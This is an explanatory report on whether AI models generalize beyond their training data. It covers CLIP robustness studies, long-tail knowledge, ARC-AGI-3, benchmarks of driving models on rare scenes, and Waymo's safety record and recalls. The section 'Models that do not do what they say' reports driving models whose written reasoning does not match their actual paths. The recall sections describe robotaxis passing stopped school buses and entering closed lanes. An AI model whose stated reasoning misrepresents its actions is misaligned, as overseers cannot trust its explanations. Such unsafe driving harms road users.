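The trend line comes from ordinary ImageNet models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of these models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. If an ordinary model and a CLIP model both score 75 per cent on ImageNet, the ordinary model should score about 63 per cent on ImageNetV2 and the CLIP model about 69, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points. An ordinary model that improves to 80 per cent on ImageNet and 68 per cent on ImageNetV2 has become more accurate, but its effective robustness is still zero.

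CLIP's advantage shrank when developers specialised it. When OpenAI fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using the ImageNet training set, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), however, finds that CLIP keeps significant robustness after further training on ImageNet, though less than before. Companies developing driving systems, such as NVIDIA, also take a broadly pretrained model and train it further on their own recordings, so they may lose some of the breadth they wanted from it.

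OpenAI's researchers doubted that CLIP had solved the problem of generalizing beyond its training data. It correctly identified only 88 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old and easy test, and a very simple classifier working from raw pixels did better. When the researchers searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no images resembling these digits. They called it "a naive assumption" that a large enough collection would make everything in-distribution. CLIP could also be close to random at judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph, a task unlikely to appear in its training data. CLIP dates from 2021, and current models may do much better on both tasks.

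### Tracing the robustness to the data

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of its training set, the variety of its training images, the use of text in training, the phrases used at test time, and the training objective. Earlier work had already provided evidence against size, since more data of the same kind moves a model along the trend line.

To isolate the effect of text, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on the photographs with this text and others on the same photographs with category labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

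Fang and colleagues then trained a model on a more varied set of about 15 million Flickr photographs, using almost no language. The model first learned from the pictures alone, and then from category labels that the researchers made by searching the captions for category names, which worked for about one picture in nine. It scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the same photographs with their full captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 per cent. The phrases and the objective also made little difference, so Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of images was the main cause.

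*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) disputes Fang and colleagues' conclusion that captions play a minor role. But even if they are right, varied training data could help either by teaching a model more general features or just by being more likely to contain pictures like those in the test.

### Removing near copies and whole styles

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the narrowest version of the coverage explanation, that CLIP does well because it has trained on nearly identical pictures. One of their tests used black-and-white sketches of ImageNet objects:

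1. For each test sketch, they measured how similar the closest ImageNet training image was.
2. They removed every image from a large web collection that was more similar to the sketch than that.
3. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what remained.

Removing near copies of the test sketches from CLIP's training data took out 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent, but the trend line for ordinary ImageNet models predicted only about 14 per cent. CLIP therefore kept roughly 85 per cent of its advantage, so the near copies explained little of it.

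The experiment left a broader version of the explanation open. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the researchers removed the closest sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style instead. They labelled 19,000 web images as natural, ambiguous or *renditions*, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and used most of these to train a classifier that sorted the rest of the collection. They then trained CLIP models on sets of 57 million images and tested them on photographs and renditions:

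| Training set | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, the model lost more than half its accuracy on them but none on photographs. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets as small as 4 million images. At every size, the model trained without renditions was about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as the model trained on random web images. They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", and they expect the same at larger scales.

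"Illusion" is too strong a word, because a score of 17.8 per cent is still far above guessing among so many categories. The researchers also found that a model trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, so it must have learned something useful about drawings from the photographs.

The two experiments are easier to reconcile if generalization depends on what remains in the data. Even the most heavily pruned collection from the 2023 experiment contained around 11 million renditions, so its model could combine what it had learned about sketches with what it had learned about dogs. The model trained only on natural images had no sketches to learn from. Broad pretraining thus seems to help a lot with new combinations of familiar parts and much less with a setting that is missing from the data. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because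 the experiments differ in size and use different test sets. The strict filter in the 2024 experiment also removed ambiguous images, such as collages, which might have helped a model connect photographs with drawings.

For a car, the falling mattress is like the sketch of a dog if mattresses, trucks and moving traffic are all common in the data. A country whose road markings never appear in the data is more like the missing style. Even if the car failed on its first encounter there, pretraining could help it learn the new setting faster by reducing the number of local examples it needs.

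### Rare concepts and rare facts

Most real cases fall between complete absence and ample coverage. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) relates a model's accuracy on a concept to the number of times that concept appears in its pretraining data. The relationship is roughly

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of appearances)

where a and b are constants. If b were 5 percentage points, raising accuracy on a concept from 40 to 60 per cent would take 10,000 times as many examples of it. This is what the paper means when it concludes that linear gains require exponentially more data.

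The formula has no value for a concept that never appears, because zero has no logarithm, and the paper's main graphs leave such concepts out. When the researchers included them, average accuracy on them was significantly lower than on concepts that did appear. These concepts matter most for an open world, because the question is whether a model can handle what its data lack.

Developers can generate extra examples of a rare concept instead of collecting them from the web, as Cheng and colleagues did with clips of trucks carrying trees. The logarithmic curve is therefore less of a problem for a developer who already knows which concept is missing and can generate examples than for one who waits for a larger web crawl to supply rare concepts.

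For each question in a test of factual knowledge, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about where an obscure poet was born, these would be documents mentioning both the poet and the town. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with little support in the data. Letting a model look up relevant documents reduced the problem.

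This result is weaker evidence about generalization than it might seem, because nobody can work out a poet's birthplace from general principles. A model can lack that fact without failing to reason. Road situations can require either reasoning or specific knowledge. A driver can work out where a falling mattress may land, but may have to look up an unfamiliar road marking.

*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) comes closer to testing inference. It used logical rules to generate 108,000 statements about common and rare subjects, and asked language models to identify the incorrect ones. GPT-4 performed 21 per cent worse on the rare subjects. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and a wrong answer could still come from a missing fact rather than faulty inference.

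*CoLoTa* (2025) tests common-sense reasoning about obscure people and things, and notes that earlier work had mostly studied memorization of facts. Suppose a model is asked whether a little-known composer of the 1700s could have owned a telephone. It needs to know when the composer lived and that telephones came later. If it answers correctly once it has the dates, it lacked a fact, but if it still answers wrongly, it has failed to apply knowledge that it almost certainly has.

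*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews this literature and finds that scaling has improved average performance, but that models still fail on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge. It describes these failures as poorly characterised, which makes it hard to know how fast the newest models are reducing them.

### Tests built to be unfamiliar

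Researchers can build a test after a model's training data is fixed, instead of removing data. OpenAI's check for test images copied into CLIP's training data included two such test sets. One was ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints. Its photographs were newer than CLIP's training data, so the training data could not include them.

Using test images made after the training cut-off rules out copies in the training data, but not similar pictures. The web already had many pictures of chairs and kettles before anyone took the ObjectNet photographs. Copies were also a small problem for CLIP. Across 35 data sets, a median of 2.2 per cent of test images had a detectable copy in its training data, and these copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 per cent. To show that a model goes beyond its data, a test made after the cut-off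 therefore also needs to contain a new kind of content.

*LAION-C* (2025) is a benchmark intended to be out-of-distribution even for vision models trained on web-scale data. It also reports a study of students in a psychophysics laboratory. Human results are useful in such tests because an image can be hard for a model simply because nobody can recognise it.

The first two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark consist of puzzles in which a system sees a few examples and has to infer the rule. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first version stayed below 20 per cent for five years, until 2024. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes plans for hundreds of "never-before-seen" environments that require exploration, planning and memory.

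The scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) rewards quick learning. A system's score on each level it completes depends on how many actions it took compared with a human baseline. The count includes actions taken to work out the rules, so a system that wins by trying everything scores badly. The final score is an average across all the games. Because it reflects efficiency as well as success, a score of 60 per cent does not mean that the system completed 60 per cent of the games.

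The best AI system scored 0.50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at the benchmark's release in March 2026, according to a figure revised in April by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games.

If the model earned that score by working out unfamiliar rules as it played, the result counts against the claim that learned systems cannot handle novelty. Gigerenzer's stable-world principle holds in part that complex algorithms need plentiful data about a situation to do well in it. The result would weaken that part too, because players have to discover each game's rules and goals by exploring. But developers may have trained newer models on other games with hidden rules, in which case the kind of task would be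 familiar even though each ARC-AGI-3 game was new.

The other part of the principle, that the situation must be stable, remains untested. Each game has fixed rules, so whatever a player discovers stays true, which is not guaranteed on a street.

Exploration is also safer in a game, where a player who tries an action to see what it does loses only some efficiency. A car can't safely find out whether a flooded road is passable by driving into it, so it has to respond well enough on its first attempt or recognise that it should stop. An average score across many games doesn't show how often a system would do that.

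### An experiment that would separate coverage from generalization

Coverage and generalization predict different results if researchers remove a type of situation from the data and then make the model larger. For driving, the experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose a type of situation, such as loads falling from vehicles, and remove every example from both the fleet's recordings and the pretraining data, including written descriptions.
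2. Train models of several sizes on the reduced data, and matching models on the full data.
3. Compare how often the two sets of models fail in simulated scenes of falling loads, and check that they drive equally well on ordinary roads.

If larger models only benefit from coverage, those trained on the reduced data should stay well behind at every size, but if they generalize better, the gap should narrow as model size increases. The experiment with renditions did not test this because it varied the amount of training data but not model size.

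The result would depend on how much the researchers removed from the training data. If they removed only falling mattresses, the model could still learn from falling ladders, so removing every loose object would be a much harder test. They should therefore repeat the experiment with narrower and broader removals, and report how far a situation can be from the remaining data before the model fails. They should test new conventions separately, for example by giving the model the written rule and checking whether it drives accordingly.

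Only a developer with access to both the pretraining data and the fleet's recordings could do all this, and retraining large models many times would be expensive. A cheaper experiment would be to freeze a driving model and record how it handles types of situation that first appear after its training cut-off, before engineers correct anything. The share it handles correctly on the first encounter would measure generalization in a changing world, which neither the CLIP experiments nor ARC-AGI-3 can do. Collecting enough cases would take time, and the researchers would have to define in advance what counts as new. Otherwise, they could always find something in the training data that resembled a situation the model had handled correctly.

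## What tests of driving models on rare scenes have found

Driving researchers mostly test models on collections of rare scenes instead of removing situations from the training data. In an *open-loop* test, a model receives recorded camera images and proposes a path for the next few seconds, which researchers compare with the path the human driver took. The car doesn't follow the proposed path, so the next images still come from the human's route. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator moves the car according to the model's output, generates the new view and repeats the cycle.

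Suppose a model steers 5 centimetres too far left every half-second. Over five seconds, an open-loop test records ten small errors. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up to half a metre, and the car's cameras may then capture a view that no human driver recorded.

### More data and larger models

*Scaling studies* measure how performance changes as developers add data or computing power. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) used about 4 million short recordings of human driving, some 30,000 hours, covering 23 types of scenario. Open-loop performance improved as a power law in the amount of data, but closed-loop performance did not follow this pattern. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the study's main result for the long tail was that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding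 randomly chosen ones. This agrees with Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, although someone had to decide beforehand which scenarios were rare.

Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* found closer agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results. Waymo had more than 16 times as much driving data and used different models, so the difference in findings has several possible causes. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) extended this research to larger models and more cameras.

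To study what models learn as their data grow, Jeon and colleagues trained a simple imitation model on up to about 90,000 scenes. Its closed-loop results improved little after the first 20,000. They then tested whether a very simple classifier could predict, from the model's internal activity alone, where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Such a classifier can succeed only if the model already holds this information in an accessible form.

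With more data, the models became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle appeared too late. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to correct a wrong prediction, the car's planned path became safer. The models also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. The models had apparently learned to rely on traffic that did not matter. These were small research models, so commercial models may not level off at the same point.

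### Who decides what is rare

To build its set of 4,021 rare segments, Waymo combined an automatic filter with human reviewers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, gave a foundation model a larger role:

1. They cut driving logs from Motional, a driverless-car company, into 30-second clips.
2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro watched the front-camera video of each clip, rated its difficulty from 1 to 10 and assigned it to a predefined type, such as road works.
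3. Human experts checked the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72 per cent of them.
4. The experts marked the moment when the car had to make a decision, and the researchers kept ten seconds on either side.

This produced 20,000 clips, or about 105 hours. The confirmation rate does not measure how many difficult clips Gemini missed. If the logs contained 10,000 difficult clips, the experts would confirm 82 per cent of the flagged clips whether Gemini flagged 9,000 difficult clips and 2,000 ordinary ones, or only 900 and 200.

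Using Gemini to select clips is circular when researchers then use those clips to test foundation models. A scene that Gemini mistakes for ordinary driving never enters the test, yet similar models may well make the same mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered only 38.3 per cent of the finished benchmark's questions about the risks of alternative actions. Experts could measure how often Gemini misses such scenes by checking a random sample of the clips it rated as easy.

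Huang and colleagues also required the unusual event to have changed what the recorded car did, for example by making it brake. This excludes harmless cases, such as an odd vehicle parked well away from the road, but also any hazard the car failed to react to.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, relied more on the choice of route to find rare scenes. Over two years they recorded 1,000 nine-second scenes in south-west Germany, seeking out road works, closures, accidents and bad weather. Their data set, KITScenes LongTail, also includes night driving and overtaking at over 100 kilometres an hour, because both are uncommon in nuScenes, an older, widely used data set. Some models may have trained on plenty of night driving and fast overtaking, so the test may be less novel for them.

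### Scores on KITScenes LongTail

Several manoeuvres can be reasonable in the same scene, so Wagner and colleagues did not measure only the distance from one expert's path. Their *multi-manoeuvre score* finds which of several reference paths the model's proposal most resembles:

- 10 points for driving like the expert
- 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed
- 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction
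- 1 for leaving the road without crashing
- 0 for a crash

A weaker resemblance to one of the three acceptable kinds of path earns fewer points. A path that matches no reference gets 3.5, and jerky or winding paths lose up to 2 points. The researchers tested publicly available models without training them on the new scenes. They also tested the reasoning models with their reasoning removed, and with a simple vehicle simulation carrying out the actions that each model had described in words:

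| Model | Type | Mean score | Reasoning removed | Stated actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Conventional | 3.29 | | |
| DMAD | Conventional | 3.52 | | |
| Epona | World model | 2.74 | | |
| AutoVLA | Reasoning | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | Reasoning | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Reasoning | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Reasoning | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 |

Three of the four reasoning models beat both conventional ones, but AutoVLA scored below them. Even NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models had a median score of only 3.5, so a typical path did not closely match any good reference. The score is strict, though. The expert's own driving averaged 5.93 when the researchers reduced it to simple steering and acceleration commands and simulated those.

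The reasoning models' advantage may come from their training data. Researchers commonly develop conventional models on nuScenes, which Huang and colleagues list at 5.6 hours of driving, compared with 1,700 hours for NVIDIA's public data set.

General-purpose models provide better evidence that broad pretraining helps. Gemini 3.6 Flash (4.18), GPT-5.6 Luna (4.05) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (3.57) all scored above the conventional driving models. The general-purpose models had no driving-specific training and received only the current front-camera image, the car's recent path and the instruction. But they were also prompted to reason, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of pretraining.

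### Models that do not do what they say

A model may write that it will slow down and steer left because the right side of its lane is closed, but then output a path that goes straight ahead at constant speed. Wagner and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each scene, they extracted the steering and acceleration from the written reasoning, both for the next three seconds and for the two seconds after that, and checked whether the path contained the same four actions.

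All four actions matched in 14 per cent of scenes for Alpamayo 2, 39 per cent for OneVL and 50 per cent for the best of the ten models tested. This standard is demanding because a single mismatch fails the scene. Alpamayo 2 carried out 56 per cent of its individual actions, so if matches were independent, all four would match in about 10 per cent of scenes.

Carrying out the stated actions improved the scores of eight of the ten models. The researchers describe these models as good planners with bad decoders, the parts that produce the path. The Alpamayo models were the exceptions, because their paths were better than their explanations. Removing the reasoning changed no driving model's score by more than 0.16. When the researchers raised the randomness of the Alpamayo models' text until it became nonsense, the paths worsened only moderately.

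These results are hard to square with the idea that a driving model works out what to do about a falling mattress by writing an explanation first. *Alpamayo-R1* did report fewer close encounters for a model trained to reason, but the explanations may help mainly during training. The nuReasoning experiments support this. Huang and colleagues trained the same planning model with and without annotations that describe the scene, explain the driver's decision and assess the alternatives. They scored each path as

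score = no at-fault collision × staying on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × resemblance to the human driver)

The annotations raised the average score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100, although the model wrote no explanations during the test. A version that wrote explanations scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per decision, while a comparable version that wrote none scored 70.91 and took 0.2 seconds per decision.

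Alpamayo 1.5 scored 50.45 on this benchmark without training on its data. UniAD, which was trained on that data, scored 55.65. The two were almost equal at avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Most of the gap came from Alpamayo's lower score for driving like the recorded drivers, which matters less for safety.

Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also reason without putting its reasoning into words. Their experiments therefore do not rule out that models reason about new situations, but they show that the written explanation is a poor guide to what the car will do.

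### Synthetic versions of rare scenes

Many recordings of rare events come from a single dashcam, while driving models usually need several cameras. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, built a generator that estimates how the recording car moved and creates the missing side and rear views. The rare event itself is real. They used the results to train an Alpamayo model further and tested it in closed-loop simulation:

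| Extra training data | Driving score (higher is better) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Rare scenes with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Rare scenes with synthetic side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same, plus Waymo's rare scenes with synthetic side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Synthetic views worked almost as well as real ones. But the second row, apparently a control without selected rare scenes, already shows most of the improvement. Random driving may have helped by adapting the model to the simulator and its cameras.

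The collision rates are also less precise than they look. They appear to come from about 18 scenes, where 11.1 per cent would be two collisions and 5.6 per cent would be one, although Liu and colleagues describe 53 events. If 18 is right, using the rare scenes prevented two collisions. A model with a true crash rate of 15 per cent in such scenes would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 18 without a crash.

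Cheng and colleagues went further by generating whole clips of trucks carrying trees. They had fewer than five real clips of such trucks from hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. Their general simulator could not reliably produce objects this rare, so they adapted it to these trucks, using an equal mix of truck clips and ordinary ones. Training on the synthetic clips greatly improved detection, but the test contained only 99 labelled appearances of the trucks. They left closed-loop tests for future work, so it is unknown whether a car would also drive more safely behind such a truck.

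### One named case at a time

Cheng and colleagues adapt their simulator again for each rare case. They can also edit a single image, for example by replacing a bus with a cement mixer, and have the simulator generate the rest of the clip without further adaptation. Each repair then takes less work, but a person still has to think of the rare case to add.

A detector repaired to find trucks hidden by branches might also get better at finding trucks hidden by hay or scaffolding. Cheng and colleagues report results only for tree trucks and ordinary objects, so their results don't test this. An easy way to find out would be to test the detector on other vehicles with unusual loads and compare it with one trained only on the real clips.

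The other experiments suggest that training helps mainly on scenes similar to those in the training data. When Liu and colleagues added Waymo's rare scenes, the model's scores rose for unusual vehicles, cyclists and road works, but fell from 0.747 to 0.699 at complex intersections. They attribute the fall to a shortage of Waymo scenes in which people or traffic cones direct the traffic. On Huang and colleagues' rare scenes, the same planner design scored 52.63 when trained on NAVSIM, another driving data set, and 64.98 when trained on nuReasoning. Differences in cameras and other equipment may explain part of that gap.

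### Dangers that the scores miss

Even on rare scenes that researchers have already collected, a model can score well and still plan a dangerous path. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, asked people to compare models' paths with the expert's in 151 of Waymo's rare scenes and decide whether the model had added a threat. They judged that the model Poutine had added one in 65 per cent of scenes, and the model RAP in 51 per cent. The study defined threats broadly, including poor-quality driving. Threats of collision appeared in 17 per cent of Poutine's paths and 9 per cent of RAP's.

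Poutine's paths were closer to the expert's on average, but they added more threats. Deviating from the expert's path by a metre may be harmless on one side and lead into a cyclist on the other. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, which uses human judgements of sample paths, also gave high scores to paths that added threats. Of the highest-scoring tenth of paths, 40 per cent added a threat.

Closed-loop tests capture errors that build up, but their results depend on how the simulated road users behave. Sun and colleagues point out that a model may accelerate when it should yield and still avoid a simulated collision. If the simulated drivers always give way, the mistake does not lower the model's score.

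Neither kind of test covers situations that nobody has recorded or imagined. Let p_k be how often a known type of situation k occurs and f_k the chance that the model fails in it. Then

overall failure rate = sum over known types of (p_k × f_k) + missing mass × failure rate on new types

Tests on rare scenes estimate f_k for the types that researchers chose, but they do not estimate p_k, because the mix of scenes depends on how they were selected. Road works, for example, make up a large share of nuReasoning. Neither open-loop nor closed-loop tests measure the last term, since an open-loop test needs a recording and a closed-loop test needs a scene that somebody has put into the simulator. New types of situation turn up at their natural rate only when cars drive on public roads.

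## What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo is the only American robotaxi operator whose crash rate outsiders can compare with that of human drivers. All operators must report crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Only Waymo also discloses how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Without mileage figures, outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for Tesla or Zoox.

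Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. But they have repeatedly mishandled situations that most drivers know well, such as stopped school buses, road works and police officers directing traffic.

### Two counts of crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

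| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with 58 for the benchmark. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways.

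IIHS used older data and a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which the automation was not engaged, leaving 736 crashes. They then read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22 per cent met this standard, including 64 crashes involving Waymo cars operating without a driver.

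Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives their resulting crash rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

The researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance, so the researchers would have had to exclude 139 Waymo crashes by mistake for the rates to be equal. The study is not fully independent of Waymo, because the company supplied the mileage.

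### What the human benchmark includes

People do not report every crash to the police, but Waymo has to report even minor ones. To correct for this, Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons less favourable to its cars.

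Waymo's reported safety advantage over human drivers depends on location. Its benchmark gives extra weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense districts. With this weighting, the benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56, which puts them 90 per cent below the benchmark in San Francisco and 71 per cent below it in Phoenix.

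IIHS found the opposite order for all police-reportable crashes, with 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix. In Austin it found 4 per cent more, from a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. Comparisons between cities therefore depend heavily on the method. But even if human drivers in San Francisco were as safe as those in Phoenix, Waymo would still have about 66 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

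Streetsblog USA also considers the human benchmark far too low, because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars with fewer safety features. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It did compare its vehicles with newer cars in a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 per cent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so old cars explain little of the difference.

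According to Webull, Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, objects that crash data can miss unsafe behaviour that does not end in a collision, such as recent gridlock that robotaxis caused in San Francisco. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone also adds nothing to the crash rate.

### School buses

Waymo designs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This rule led cars to drive past stopped school buses, according to the recall notice that Waymo filed on 10 December 2025 and NHTSA published. Software released on 20 August had changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that release, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Waymo says in the notice that the rule existed earlier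 but had not caused this behaviour before the August release.

Waymo found the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

This explanation may not cover every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, so some may predate the August software. The Austin school district counted 20 citations in Austin by 1 December and said the latest came after the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

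NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports of a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus in Atlanta. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

More violations followed, including the January 2026 case in Austin in which a remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer. On 9 November 2026 the regulator announced an investigation of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The Straits Times reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026.

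The update clearly did not end the violations, but it may have made them much rarer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, or about 18 million miles at the fleet's weekly total of 2 million reported by the Atlanta newspaper. Waymo later put its weekly total at over 4 million miles, which would make about 200 million miles in the year after the update. The rate per mile fell by about 86 per cent if 60 per cent of the incidents happened after the update, but by only about 19 per cent if 90 per cent did. Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a better measure, especially since schools close in summer.

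### Floods, road works and hand signals

Waymo filed four more recalls between May and November 2026:

| Filed | Situation | Vehicles | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Floods on faster roads | 3,791 | Cars detected deep water and slowed but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; software to follow |
| June | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Cars did not recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards | Software installed 16–29 June |
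| 19 November | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving; software to follow |
| 19 November | Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | A car set off after losing sight of the officer | Software installed by 6 November |

The flood recall followed an accident in San Antonio on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Two weeks after the recall filing, cars got stuck in floodwater again, this time in Atlanta.

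NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that in Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing ramp closures and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars better at recognising closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began returning to freeways on 25 June. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them more appropriately and slow the car when it might be in one.

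Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the department calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 18 November Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. It announced the last two recalls on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

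One of the autumn incidents involved a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder. Hogan recalls in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first rolling roadblock confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. Like Koopman with the dog on the leash, he responded safely before he understood what was happening.

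The recall over hand signals concerned a crash on 8 May. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces what appears to be the federal record of this crash. That record gives the location as Austin and the speed as 8 miles an hour, with no reported injuries.

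### Familiar situations and wrong priorities

Most of these situations are familiar to human drivers, although a rolling roadblock can confuse newcomers to California. This supports Koopman's definition of edge cases, which depends on what a system was trained on rather than on how rare a situation is in the world.

However, his definition does not explain the failures well. In San Antonio, the car detected the water. In the school-bus cases covered by the recall, the cars stopped or began to stop before driving on, and in the hand-signal crash, the car obeyed the officer at first. In each case, the system identified enough of the situation to respond but then took the wrong action. Only the freeway recall cites a failure to recognise the situation, and it also cites wrong priorities.

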